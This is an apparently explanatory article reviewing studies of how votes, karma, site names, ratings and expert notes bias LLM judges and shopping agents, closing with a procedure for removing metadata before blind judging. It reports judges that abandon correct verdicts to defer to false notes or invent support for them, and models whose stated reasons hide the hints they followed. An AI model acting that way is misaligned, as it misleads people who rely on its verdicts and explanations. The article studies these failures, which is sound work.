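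The matching removes only the differences that the requirements capture. Two hotels may both have a pool and free parking, yet one may have a clearer description or a better location. If a site's pages regularly differ from other sites' in such ways, its preference score will include those differences as well as the effect of its name. Mistakes by the LLM that checked the requirements could also put unequal results into the same pair, although it agreed with human checkers about as well as they agreed with each other.

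### When the site outweighs a requirement

Song and colleagues also paired results that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better result met. They counted how often the agent chose only the worse result. The rates in the table leave out comparisons in which the agent chose both or neither.

| Site of the worse result | Site of the better result | Agent chose the worse result (median) |
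|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

When both results came from neutral sites, models chose the better one, which met one extra requirement, at odds of about 4.3 to 1. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the odds of choosing the worse result were about nine times as high. The difference between the sites therefore had about as much effect as one and a half requirements. This estimate is rough because each percentage behind it is a median over models and domains.

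Avoided sites affected the models' choices more than preferred ones did. In every domain, most models chose the worse result more often when the choice was between a neutral site and an avoided one than when it was between a preferred site and a neutral one. Xu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in scores.

Part of the gap between 68% and 2% comes from the method. Song and colleagues labelled a site as preferred if agents often chose its results in these searches, then used the same searches to count how often agents chose its results over better ones. A hotel with an unusually attractive description would raise its site's rating and also be chosen over hotels that met one more requirement. We therefore can't tell from the gap how much the site's name contributed.

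### Swapping the site names

Song and colleagues tested the effect of the source's name directly. They matched a result from a preferred site with one from an avoided site, then swapped the sources while keeping the titles and content the same. The agent saw each pair with the original and swapped sources, in both orders. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often agents chose a result when it carried the preferred source.

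| Domain | Smallest effect | Median of 12 models | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +19.2 | +40.0 | +64.7 |
| Hotels | +2.5 | +11.5 | +24.1 |
| Papers | +8.8 | +13.8 | +21.4 |

If an agent always picks one of the two results, a difference of 40 points means it picks the preferred source's result 70% of the time. All 36 effects were positive, and all but three were significant at the 1% level. These effects are much stronger evidence than the matched comparisons, because the same text appeared under both names. Hiding the sources also weakened the preferences.

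Across all domains, the common site that models avoided most strongly was an accommodation site, with scores from −19 to −52 depending on the model. Yet swapping site names had only a small effect for hotels, the smallest of any domain. This suggests that the earlier comparisons mixed the effect of the site's name with other differences, and much of the aversion may come from the content of the site's results. The two tests aren't fully comparable, since one used lists of up to ten results and the other used pairs.

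The swaps don't show whether the preference is a mistake. A shop's name can be evidence about delivery, returns or a price that the result doesn't list, and some agents explained a choice by saying the shop was usually cheap. The experiment also used only pairs from preferred and avoided sites, so the effect would probably be smaller for two ordinary sites.

### Ratings and badges in a mock store

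Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied popularity cues by building a mock online store and filling it with real Amazon listings. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers made 500 pages with randomised positions and badges and random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. A model saw a screenshot of the page and had to choose a good product for a typical person.

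The researchers then fitted a logit model, in which each product has a utility U and is chosen with probability e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. The table shows how much each feature adds to a product's utility.

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, per star | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Number of reviews (logarithm) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
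| "Overall Pick" badge from the store | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

For a product that a model would choose 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raises that share to 15.4% for Claude, 20.3% for GPT and 16.0% for Gemini. Doubling the number of reviews raises it to about 13%, 16% and 14%, respectively. The "Overall Pick" badge raises it to 24.3% for Claude, 19.9% for GPT and 42.6% for Gemini. The badge has the largest effect of the three changes for Claude and Gemini, but for GPT its effect is slightly smaller than that of the extra 0.1 stars.

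The coefficients also show that, for all three models, an extra 0.1 stars has about the same effect as tripling the number of reviews. But the formula adds the effects of ratings and review counts separately, so it can't show whether the models trust a rating of 4.9 more when it comes from 2,000 reviews than when it comes from 12, as a careful shopper would.

Using ratings is reasonable in this store. A model can't test a washing machine or a lamp, and a short listing contains little about how long either will last. Buyers have used the product, so their ratings contain information that a model can't get from the listing. A similar response to karma would be harder to defend in a model that can read all of Lindqvist's post.

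In another test, the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated product 28.7% of the time, and the older GPT-4o did so 71.7% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Some models evidently gave the rating too little weight.

Position is harder to justify as evidence, because the researchers placed the products at random. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Different models also favoured different columns. The effects of rank and badges remained when the store was presented to the models as a plain text list, so these effects don't depend on reading a screenshot.

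Since Allouah and colleagues changed the features at random, product quality can't explain the features' average effects. It is uncertain how well those effects carry over to other settings, because the models date from 2025 and the user in the experiment had expressed no preferences. The researchers also had no measure of each product's quality, so they could compare the weights that different models gave the features, but not compare those weights with the best possible ones.

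### Which comments Reddit's search quotes

The largest study of real forum comments, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), did not randomise votes. It examined Reddit Answers, a search tool on the discussion site Reddit that finds posts, selects comments from them and writes a single answer with quotations. The researchers turned real posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 questions and submitted each question three times. They then collected the full discussions behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments, and compared the comments the tool used with the unused comments in the same discussions.

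The tool strongly favoured comments with many votes. The median comment it used had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its discussion, while the median unused comment ranked above only 45%. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.53% of those selected. The tool also favoured early comments and direct replies to the post. After allowing for these features, length and several others, Goyal and colleagues found that the odds of selection were 2.88 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a comment's rank by votes.

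Comparing comments within one discussion rules out some explanations for why a search tool quotes highly voted comments, such as the popularity of the subject, but it doesn't rule out relevance. Suppose somebody asks whether hand-washing posters reduce sick days, and one comment describes a proper trial. Readers may upvote the comment because it answers the question, and the search tool may quote it for the same reason, without using the votes.

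Suppose votes and relevance have a correlation of 0.5, and the tool selects a small share of the available comments based only on relevance. Its odds of selecting a comment would then have to rise about eightfold for each standard deviation of relevance to produce the observed 2.88. A search tool could plausibly be that sensitive to relevance, so the 2.88 doesn't show that it uses votes.

Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis with only direct replies to narrow the possible explanations, since replies to other comments often don't address the original question. The figure barely changed, at 2.86, but some direct replies still answer a question much better than others. They also found that voters and the tool both favoured formal writing and disfavoured personal experience, so these shared preferences could explain some of the agreement.

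Another of their results comes closer to holding relevance fixed. Each question came from a real post, so the researchers knew of at least one relevant post that the tool could find. The tool found that post for 35.7% of the questions from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones. When a post had twice the score, its odds of being retrieved were about 16% higher in large communities and 11% higher in small ones. This suggests that the tool favours popular posts even among relevant ones, though a popular post may also have a clearer title or more text that matches the question.

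Even if votes influence the results, the language model may not be responsible, because a conventional ranking program could use them to choose posts before the model reads any. When two runs for questions from large communities retrieved the same posts, the answers were almost identical in 89.6% of cases, so nearly all the variation between runs came from retrieval. The author's karma, by contrast, had no clear overall association with selection. To measure the effect of votes, someone with access to the system would need to rerun the same questions with the vote counts shuffled, then check both the retrieved posts and the quoted comments.

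### Votes among AI agents

AI agents also vote on Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit that launched in January 2026, where they write the posts and comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months.

On Reddit, a post with twice as many comments has about twice as many upvotes on average. On Moltbook, upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a post with twice as many comments has only about 1.7 times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, the author's standing, contentious subjects or the timing of votes could explain the difference, but none did, and the cause is unknown.

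Only 0.31% of the votes were downvotes, so a low score on Moltbook usually means that few agents voted, rather than that many disapproved. A judge that treated a low score as a bad review would often be wrong.

These figures don't show whether agents follow earlier votes. A post can collect votes because agents see its score, because the site's feed gives it a better position, or because many agents like the same things. The vote totals on Moltbook don't distinguish between these causes, though De Marzo and colleagues cite other work in which AI agents followed majorities. People also write the agents' instructions, and the site can't verify that an agent acts on its own.

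Researchers control more of these conditions in a simulation. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), Peng, Tian and colleagues built one modelled on the Chinese social network Weibo. A small Qwen model played 558 users, who saw 7 to 33 posts at a time with running totals of likes and shares. An agent could read each post without responding, like it, share it, or share it with a comment.

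When the agents saw the fewest posts and had no instructions about typical behaviour, the odds that they responded to a post were about 102 times as high for each unit increase in the logarithm of its earlier likes and shares. With 33 posts, the figure was about 45. When the feed was long, telling the agents that people mostly shared posts rather than liking them made the association much stronger.

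These figures probably overstate how much the totals of likes and shares influenced the agents. Peng and colleagues randomised the number of posts and the instructions, but the likes and shares came from the agents. All 558 agents also ran on the same model, so a post that appealed to one would tend to appeal to the others, and earlier likes would predict later ones even if no agent paid attention to the total. This would be less of a problem in a group of people with varied tastes. Adding likes to randomly chosen posts, as Muchnik and colleagues did with upvotes on real comments, would show how much the totals matter.

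### A judge that can check the evidence

So far, the judges in these experiments have had only the text and metadata in their prompts. A judge that works as an agent can gather more evidence by running code, querying a database or searching the web.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether model judges that can inspect results with tools still follow a misleading note. Four models judged whether other agents had completed tasks such as moving files, changing a database or fixing software. The researchers had an independent answer for every task. Each model first gave three verdicts without a note, and the majority was taken as its judgement. It then gave three more after reading a note saying that an expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

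The table combines the results from all five sets of tasks, about 980 in total for each judge.

| Judge | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

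The judges followed false notes even when they had access to evidence. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the right place in a database, then marked the work as failed because the expert had said it was incomplete. A panel of three models classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's as this kind of deference, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it.

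All four judges were more likely to accept the note when it was true than when it was false. The evidence they gathered may have helped them tell true notes from false ones. But notes were true only on tasks the judge had first got wrong, and those tasks were probably harder, so the judge may instead have been less confident in its first verdict.

The note was also a severe test, because it always contradicted the judge's first verdict and was therefore right only about a quarter of the time. A real expert should be right much more often, and following a more reliable note could raise a judge's accuracy. The judges had no information about how reliable the expert was.

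With the expert's note, 26% of right verdicts became wrong, compared with 8% with a much weaker note whose author admitted to only skimming the work. Some verdicts would have changed without a note, even though taking the majority of three reduces such noise. Chance could therefore account for part of the 8%, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two notes.

False notes misled the two Claude models more often in runs with more investigation steps, and the other two models less often. The extra investigation didn't necessarily make the Claude models easier to mislead, since difficult tasks may both require more steps and leave more room for doubt.

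Votes are a weaker and less specific cue than an expert's verdict. A score of "142 karma" isn't a claim that Lindqvist's argument is sound, and in a related test with Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a source without making a claim had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of equal length. Negative karma might matter more, because on four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to get the judges to fail good work than to pass bad work.

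A cue's effect also depends on where the judge encounters it. Brown and colleagues found that the expert's note had roughly half as much effect when they put it in the record of the work as when they put it in the judge's instructions or in a final message from the user. An agent that opens Lindqvist's post in a browser would find the karma among the material it is inspecting. If the same is true of votes, the karma would influence the agent less there than in a prompt that says the post has 142 karma.

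## How metadata acts inside the model, and whether the model admits it

The position of a cue in the prompt matters partly because most language models read in one direction. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each. This list is the token's representation. It depends on the token itself and on everything before it, but on nothing after it. If the tokens are x₁, x₂ and so on, the representation of the i-th token is

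hᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ).

If "142 karma" appears above Lindqvist's post, it can alter how the model represents a sentence such as "I doubt the posters did it", because the model reads the karma first. If the karma appears below the post, the post's words have exactly the representations they would have in a blind judgement with the same instructions before the text. But the karma can still affect the score, because the model produces the score last and can draw on every earlier token.

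### Cues that arrive after the text

Labels can have a large effect on a model's judgement even when they come after the texts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two texts, with invented labels printed after both. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Because the labels came after both answers, they could not change the model's representation of either one, so they must have affected how it compared the answers or reached its verdict.

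Brown and colleagues came closest to testing position directly. The expert's note had about half as much effect when it was in the record of the work as when it was in the instructions before the record or in a final message after it. But in the record, the note also appeared as a message from the agent under review, so it may have had less effect because of its apparent author rather than its position.

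None of these experiments moved the same vote count from above a text to below it. Xu and colleagues' results can't isolate the effect of position either, because the source labels they put before the answer differed in content from the reviewer notes they put after it.

When a judge has tools, an early cue can also change which evidence it collects. Brown and colleagues compared investigations with and without the note. In about a third of the cases where the note corrected a wrong verdict, the judge made a useful check that it had skipped without the note. The note sometimes led other judges, mostly smaller ones, to stop investigating as soon as they found something that agreed with it.

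### Karma as a cue or as a prediction

The order of text and metadata also matters during training, because language models learn by predicting the next token. If a comment's karma comes before its text, the model learns to predict the text from the karma, or P(comment | karma). If the karma comes afterwards, the model learns to predict the karma from the text, or P(karma | comment).

In *Virtual Comments*, Gwern suggests a use for the second order. A developer would train a model on LessWrong's posts and comments, then have it simulate how well-known users might comment on an unpublished draft. If the training data placed karma after each comment, the model would write a comment and then predict its score. The program could discard comments with low predicted scores before the author saw them.

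A simpler method is to put a high karma score in the prompt and let the model write a comment to match. Gwern describes a problem that arose when Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, tried this with models that had no chatbot training. Highly voted comments often contain strong evidence, such as citations or personal experience, so the model may make up evidence. A simulated Gwern might claim to have tried an idea over a hundred times without success, even if the idea is too new for anyone to have tried.

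Although this problem concerns writing rather than judging, it shows that a karma figure at the start can create strong expectations about the text that follows. A judge with similar expectations might find Lindqvist's comparison with the office across the road more convincing below "142 karma" than below "3 karma". This is a guess, and a paired test alone couldn't confirm it, because the test measures only the change in the score, not how the karma caused it.

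A model that reads a comment and then predicts its karma can't copy the answer from the page. Its prediction would be a blind judgement of how popular the comment will be, which may differ from how good it is.

### What pretraining teaches about sites

Models are first exposed to web metadata in pretraining, the stage when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. Some of that text contains author names, addresses and vote counts that the extraction program did not remove. Developers can also add metadata on purpose. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the finished model also works without a domain.

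*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of metadata. A model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average performance across nine tasks of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic or format did not noticeably change the speed of training.

The benefit from addresses suggests that the model learns something about what each site publishes. That knowledge could include the site's reputation, which the model might later apply when judging a new text from the same site. The failure of quality scores is harder to interpret for karma. A model may recognise an educational text from its first few lines, which would make a quality score redundant. Karma, however, depends partly on things outside the text, such as audience size, and the experiment didn't include votes.

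Training with metadata can also affect how a model handles text that has none. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied artificial languages generated by formal grammars. Training with metadata improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, possibly because a long prompt contains enough clues for the model to infer the missing metadata. If so, a model might infer where a long essay came from even when the prompt doesn't name the site.

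These studies measured how well models learn, and none tested a model as a judge. Pretraining is a likely origin of models' preferences for some sources, although the word counts by Khan and colleagues didn't explain how models rank news outlets.

### How preference training creates a shortcut

After pretraining, developers often train models on pairs of responses, one better than the other. Song and colleagues tested whether this training can create a preference for a source. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Each response contained a choice between two products, and the better choice was the product that met more of the user's requirements.

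The researchers replaced the products' real sources with made-up ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. In one version of the training data, Kelto's name was on the better product in 80% of the 5,000 pairs. The name never determined which product counted as better, so a model could have learned the task perfectly from the descriptions alone.

Song and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of products that met the requirements equally well. Three small models chose the favoured source 70 to 75% of the time, averaged over three pairs of made-up names. They chose it 25 to 29% of the time when it had been on the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, and close to 50% of the time when the training pairs were balanced.

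The same training also changed the models' preference for a familiar name. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54 to 63% of equal pairs. Training with Amazon on 80% of the better products raised this to 78 to 83%, and reversing this pattern lowered it to 18 to 25%. Training on balanced pairs nearly removed the preference, so rebalancing may be a remedy.

The shortcut makes sense if the model reads imperfectly. Suppose it can identify the better product from the descriptions 75% of the time. Following the source would be right 80% of the time, so training rewards the model for relying on the source's name, especially when the descriptions are hard to compare. If the model read perfectly, the name would add no accuracy, because the descriptions would be enough to identify the better product.

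Votes could become a shortcut in the same way. If the people who rank responses can see vote counts, or if developers use votes to decide which of two forum comments is better and leave the counts in the text, the preferred text will usually have more votes. A judge trained on those pairs might learn to prefer whichever text has the higher count. Song and colleagues show that a modest amount of training can produce such a preference, but they don't show that commercial models acquired theirs this way.

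### When the text leaves something out

A learned association may matter most when a text lacks a fact that the judge needs. In Song and colleagues' study, some shopping agents that had to find a product below a certain price chose one whose listing gave no price, and justified the choice by calling the shop cheap.

The researchers added the same suitable price to both products in each pair to test whether missing prices caused the preference. The last column compares the resulting reduction with the original share's excess over 50%.

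| Agent | Preferred source chosen, no price added | Same price added to both | Part of the excess over 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 6% |

Missing prices seem to explain much of the preference in two small models but very little of it in Qwen3.5-27B. Some of the remaining preference may come from other differences between the listings or from other missing facts, such as delivery times.

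Lindqvist's post also leaves out details, such as how many people work in either office, and a judge might take high karma as a sign that readers had checked them.

### A direction inside the judge

Training experiments show where a preference can come from. Xu and colleagues looked for its effect inside a finished model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. The model builds its representations in layers, each revising the output of the one before. At every layer, the researchers recorded the representation of the prompt's last token, just before the model begins its reply. They did this for the same answer with and without a cue, such as a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful.

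They used only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score strongly in the expected direction, with a threshold of two points. Subtracting one representation from the other gives

Δh = h(answer with cue) − h(answer without cue).

The typical value of Δh across many answers gives a direction in the space of possible representations. The researchers also derived directions by finding the boundary that best separates representations with a cue from those without. The two kinds of direction had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so they were clearly related but far from identical.

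Next, Xu and colleagues changed the representation at one layer while the model was running:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. They tested this on three kinds of unfavourable cue. Adding the direction to an answer without a cue lowered its score as a real cue would. Subtracting it from an answer with a cue brought the score back close to its original value.

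Any large push might disturb the scores, so the researchers also pushed by the same amount in random directions. These pushes moved the scores at most about a tenth as far as the matching direction did. The matching direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of a direction taken from a different kind of cue, which in turn had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one. Different cues therefore seem to affect the score partly through a shared pathway. Multiplying these ratios gives the matching direction roughly 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one, so the tenfold difference is only approximate.

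### Predicting which scores will fall

The directions also helped predict which cues would lower a score. Xu and colleagues measured how far each representation lay along the directions, then trained a simple statistical model to identify answers that would lose at least one point. They tested it on three benchmarks they had not used to find the directions or train the predictor.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen answer whose score fell than to one whose score did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The simple predictor reached 0.82 on the new benchmarks and 0.85 on familiar ones. A more complex predictor reached 0.93 on familiar benchmarks but only 0.75 on new ones, so it had probably learned details that didn't carry over. A language model that saw only the text reached 0.63.

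The comparison with 0.63 gives the internal predictor an advantage, because it uses the judge's state just before the judge produces its score. By the last layers, that state should contain a lot of information about the score. The result shows that the judge's state contains useful warning signs, but not that a developer could predict the problem before running the judge.

A similar predictor detected whether an answer carried an unfavourable cue with an AUC of about 0.97. Detecting a cue was easier than predicting a lower score, which suggests that many cues leave a trace in the judge's state without changing the score, so a developer who finds a trace still has to check whether the score changed.

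Xu and colleagues conclude that their direction is sufficient to change scores, but they don't claim that a real cue works only through it. One way to test this would be to run the judge with a reviewer note, replace selected parts of its internal state with those from a run without the note, and check which replacements return the score to what it was without the note.

The method for choosing the direction also makes it harder to interpret. Because the researchers selected cases in which an unfavourable cue lowered the score, the direction may partly represent a low score, not just the reviewers' opinion. They also made each push nearly as large as possible while keeping at least 93% of replies valid and the answers in a reasonable order. For the note about unhappy reviewers, they pushed at one of the model's last layers, where the computation is already close to the final number.

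Two other open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, showed similar patterns in their representations, but both models are fairly small. Finding a direction that represents votes doesn't establish whether a judge is making a mistake, since a judge that used genuine votes sensibly would need to represent them too.

### Reasons written after the verdict

Few users can inspect a model's internal state, so many will look at its explanation. In *The Silent Judge*, date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions, but neither of the two models tested mentioned a date or source label in any explanation. They wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

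The prompt made this outcome more likely because it called for the number of the better answer first, then a brief reason why that answer was better. The model generates text in order, so it had already given its verdict when it began the explanation, and the instruction directed that explanation towards the answer's merits. An explanation produced this way is closer to a justification of the verdict than a record of how the model reached it.

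In their larger 2026 study, Marioriyad and colleagues tested six models with more kinds of labels. The table shows some of the more revealing results. The net effect is how much more often the judge chose the first text when it carried one label than when it carried the other.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Net effect on choices | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
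| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Stories | 29 points | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

The dates affected Qwen's choices about equally for factual answers and stories, but its explanations mentioned them far more often for factual answers. They also often mentioned ethnicity labels, which barely changed its choices overall. Mentions of a label are therefore a poor measure of its influence, and a judge's explanation may not show whether karma affected its choice.

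Tapwal and colleagues found that labels changed models' explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. They gave five small open models pairs of summaries that were mostly paraphrases of each other, and labelled each summary as the work of an LLM or an older summarising program. In cases where the verdict didn't change, the average difference from the explanation given without labels was about 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite.

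That number is surprisingly high. Under the researchers' formula, it would mean that the two explanations had nearly opposite meanings, although both defended the same verdict on the same summaries. In the same study, padding a summary with extra words produced differences of only 0.08 to 0.28. The larger figures may instead be another measure the researchers define, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

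Some rewording is natural whenever a prompt changes, so it matters more whether the explanations moved towards the labels. Tapwal and colleagues scored an explanation 1 if its wording was closer to the description of the label the cue favoured, 0 if closer to that of the other label, and 0.5 for a tie. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43, and three of the five models averaged 0.10 or less. Without the same scores for blind explanations, we can't conclude that the labels moved the explanations towards them.

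Under the ordinary prompt, judges that first saw false labels changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts when given the true ones. The summaries in each pair were nearly equivalent, so the text gave the judges little reason to keep a verdict. Some judges might also have changed verdicts if the researchers had just asked again, which the study didn't test.

### Reasons written before the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so their reasoning could influence the verdict in a way that a later explanation can't. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reveals the use of a hint. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, including answers hidden in metadata. When a hint influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

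In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The metadata hint was a block of tags that looked like part of the question's file and contained an "answer key". Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model's reasoning presented the hint as something the answer depended on.

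A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. The table combines the two studies.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint | Hint words in the reasoning but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
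| The answer is in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 62.7% |

These models' reasoning was much more informative than the short explanations in *The Silent Judge*, but in about 30% of the answers that followed the metadata hint, it didn't acknowledge relying on the hint. Across all hints, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not strongly related to model size.

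These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The rate for the professor rose from 53.9% to 97.3% under a looser method that accepted simple mentions. For example, a model might write that a professor prefers B, claim to work out the answer independently, and then choose B. A word search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter reader might not.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies used different criteria, so the increase is weak evidence that reasoning has become more honest.

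The last column of the table matters most to anyone who sees only the final answer. When a model followed a hint, hint words appeared in its reasoning but not its answer in 55.4% of cases. The share was the same for metadata hints. Hint words appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of cases. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word, although its reasoning did in 93% of cases.

A model that leaves a hint out of its answer isn't necessarily concealing it, since the prompt asked only for a choice of option, not a justification. The word search was also crude: it counted "source" as a reference to the metadata hint, for example, and longer reasoning is more likely to contain such a word by chance.

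An answer key is also a much stronger hint than karma, because it gives the answer. A model that reads "142 karma" has to decide what the number implies about the post, and may never spell that out in its reasoning. So an editor can't use the rates for answer keys to estimate how often a judge's reasoning would mention Lindqvist's karma.

Among the newer judges in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 often made the influence visible by writing down the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B more often stopped investigating early or invented support for the note. A person checking the explanations could notice a judge overruling its own findings because of an expert, but might easily miss a judge failing the work for breaking a requirement that wasn't in the task.

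## Removing the metadata before the model judges

A judge's explanation may not mention karma that influenced its score, so checking explanations is an unreliable safeguard. Removing the karma from the prompt is safer. The model may still guess or remember how readers received a post, but it can't copy the karma from the prompt.

### The procedure

A developer can get a blind judgement in six steps:

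1. Request the post through the site's structured interface, if it has one. Otherwise, run a program that extracts the main text from the page.
2. List the fields the judge needs, usually the title and body, and copy only those into the prompt. This leaves out the votes, author, site, address, date, rank and comments.
3. Search the body for names and for remarks about votes, and replace them with neutral wording.
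4. Compare a sample of the cleaned texts with the original pages.
5. Send each text to the judge in a new conversation, without earlier scores or access to the web.
6. Save the score before any program looks up the votes.

In step 2, a list of fields to keep is safer than a list of things to delete, because a site can display votes in many places. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, a post by the LessWrong user TurnTrout, includes browser filters that hide karma and agreement votes. LessWrong alone needs 15 rules, including separate ones for the top of a post, the foot of a post, the table of contents and search results. If the site adds another vote display, these filters will miss it, but a program that copies only the title and body will still leave it out.

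Lindqvist's original post needs no masking, since the body names nobody and doesn't mention votes. But suppose Lindqvist later adds this paragraph:

```
Edit: Thanks for all the upvotes! jpk asked how many people work
across the road. About forty, the same as here. My earlier post
on the Quayside Forum has the monthly figures.
```

Step 3 would change it to this:

```
Edit: A reader asked how many people work across the road. About
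forty, the same as here. My earlier post has the monthly figures.
```

Deleting the whole edit would be easier, but the judge would then no longer see the size of the other office, a detail that makes Lindqvist's comparison more convincing.

### Getting the text from the page

A structured interface is usually the best source because it separates different kinds of information. On LessWrong, for example, a program that requests only the post's Markdown page doesn't receive the replies. If the program accepts only Markdown and a page has no Markdown version, LessWrong returns an error. That is better than silently sending the ordinary page, which shows the votes.

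LessWrong and the EA Forum have also offered a query interface that returns only the fields a program requests. A post's record includes its score, vote count and author's karma, but a program can leave these out by not requesting them.

Many sites have no such interface, so the developer needs an extractor, a program that tries to separate a page's main content from its menus, adverts and other clutter. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 extractors on 1,497 pages of seven types. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the extracted words that belong to the main content with the share of the main content that the program extracted. A perfect score is 1. Foley also checked whether the output included required phrases and left out unwanted ones. The table shows four of the 13 extractors.

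| Extractor | F1, articles | F1, forum pages | Required phrases kept, all pages | Unwanted phrases let through, all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura | 0.93 | 0.79 | 75.6% | 9.6% |
| Resiliparse | 0.87 | 0.76 | 74.5% | 22.8% |
| Trafilatura | 0.92 | 0.58 | 69.5% | 6.6% |
| dom-smoothie | 0.90 | 0.52 | 65.6% | 6.9% |

Foley developed rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, but it also scored highest among the seven extractors tested on a separate set of 511 pages.

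MinerU-HTML (also called Dripper), an extractor built on a small language model, does well on forums too, scoring 0.79 in Foley's test. *AICC* (2025) reports a score of 0.77 for it on the forum and question-and-answer pages of another benchmark, and *Dripper* (2025) reports 0.85. Trafilatura scored about 0.58 in all three evaluations.

These results are only a rough guide for blind judging because the benchmarks count replies as part of a forum page's main content. An extractor can score well by keeping the comments that a blind judge shouldn't see. Foley attributes some of the low forum scores to programs that discard anything the page's code labels as a comment. Discarding comments could be useful for blind judging, as long as the program keeps the opening post.

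F1 is also nearly useless for detecting whether an extractor has left in a vote count. The main content of a typical forum page in Foley's collection is about 4,800 characters long, or roughly 800 words. If an extractor returned all of it plus "142 karma", its F1 would still be 0.999.

According to Trafilatura's *Python usage*, the program returns plain text without metadata by default. It also includes comments by default, so the developer has to turn them off.

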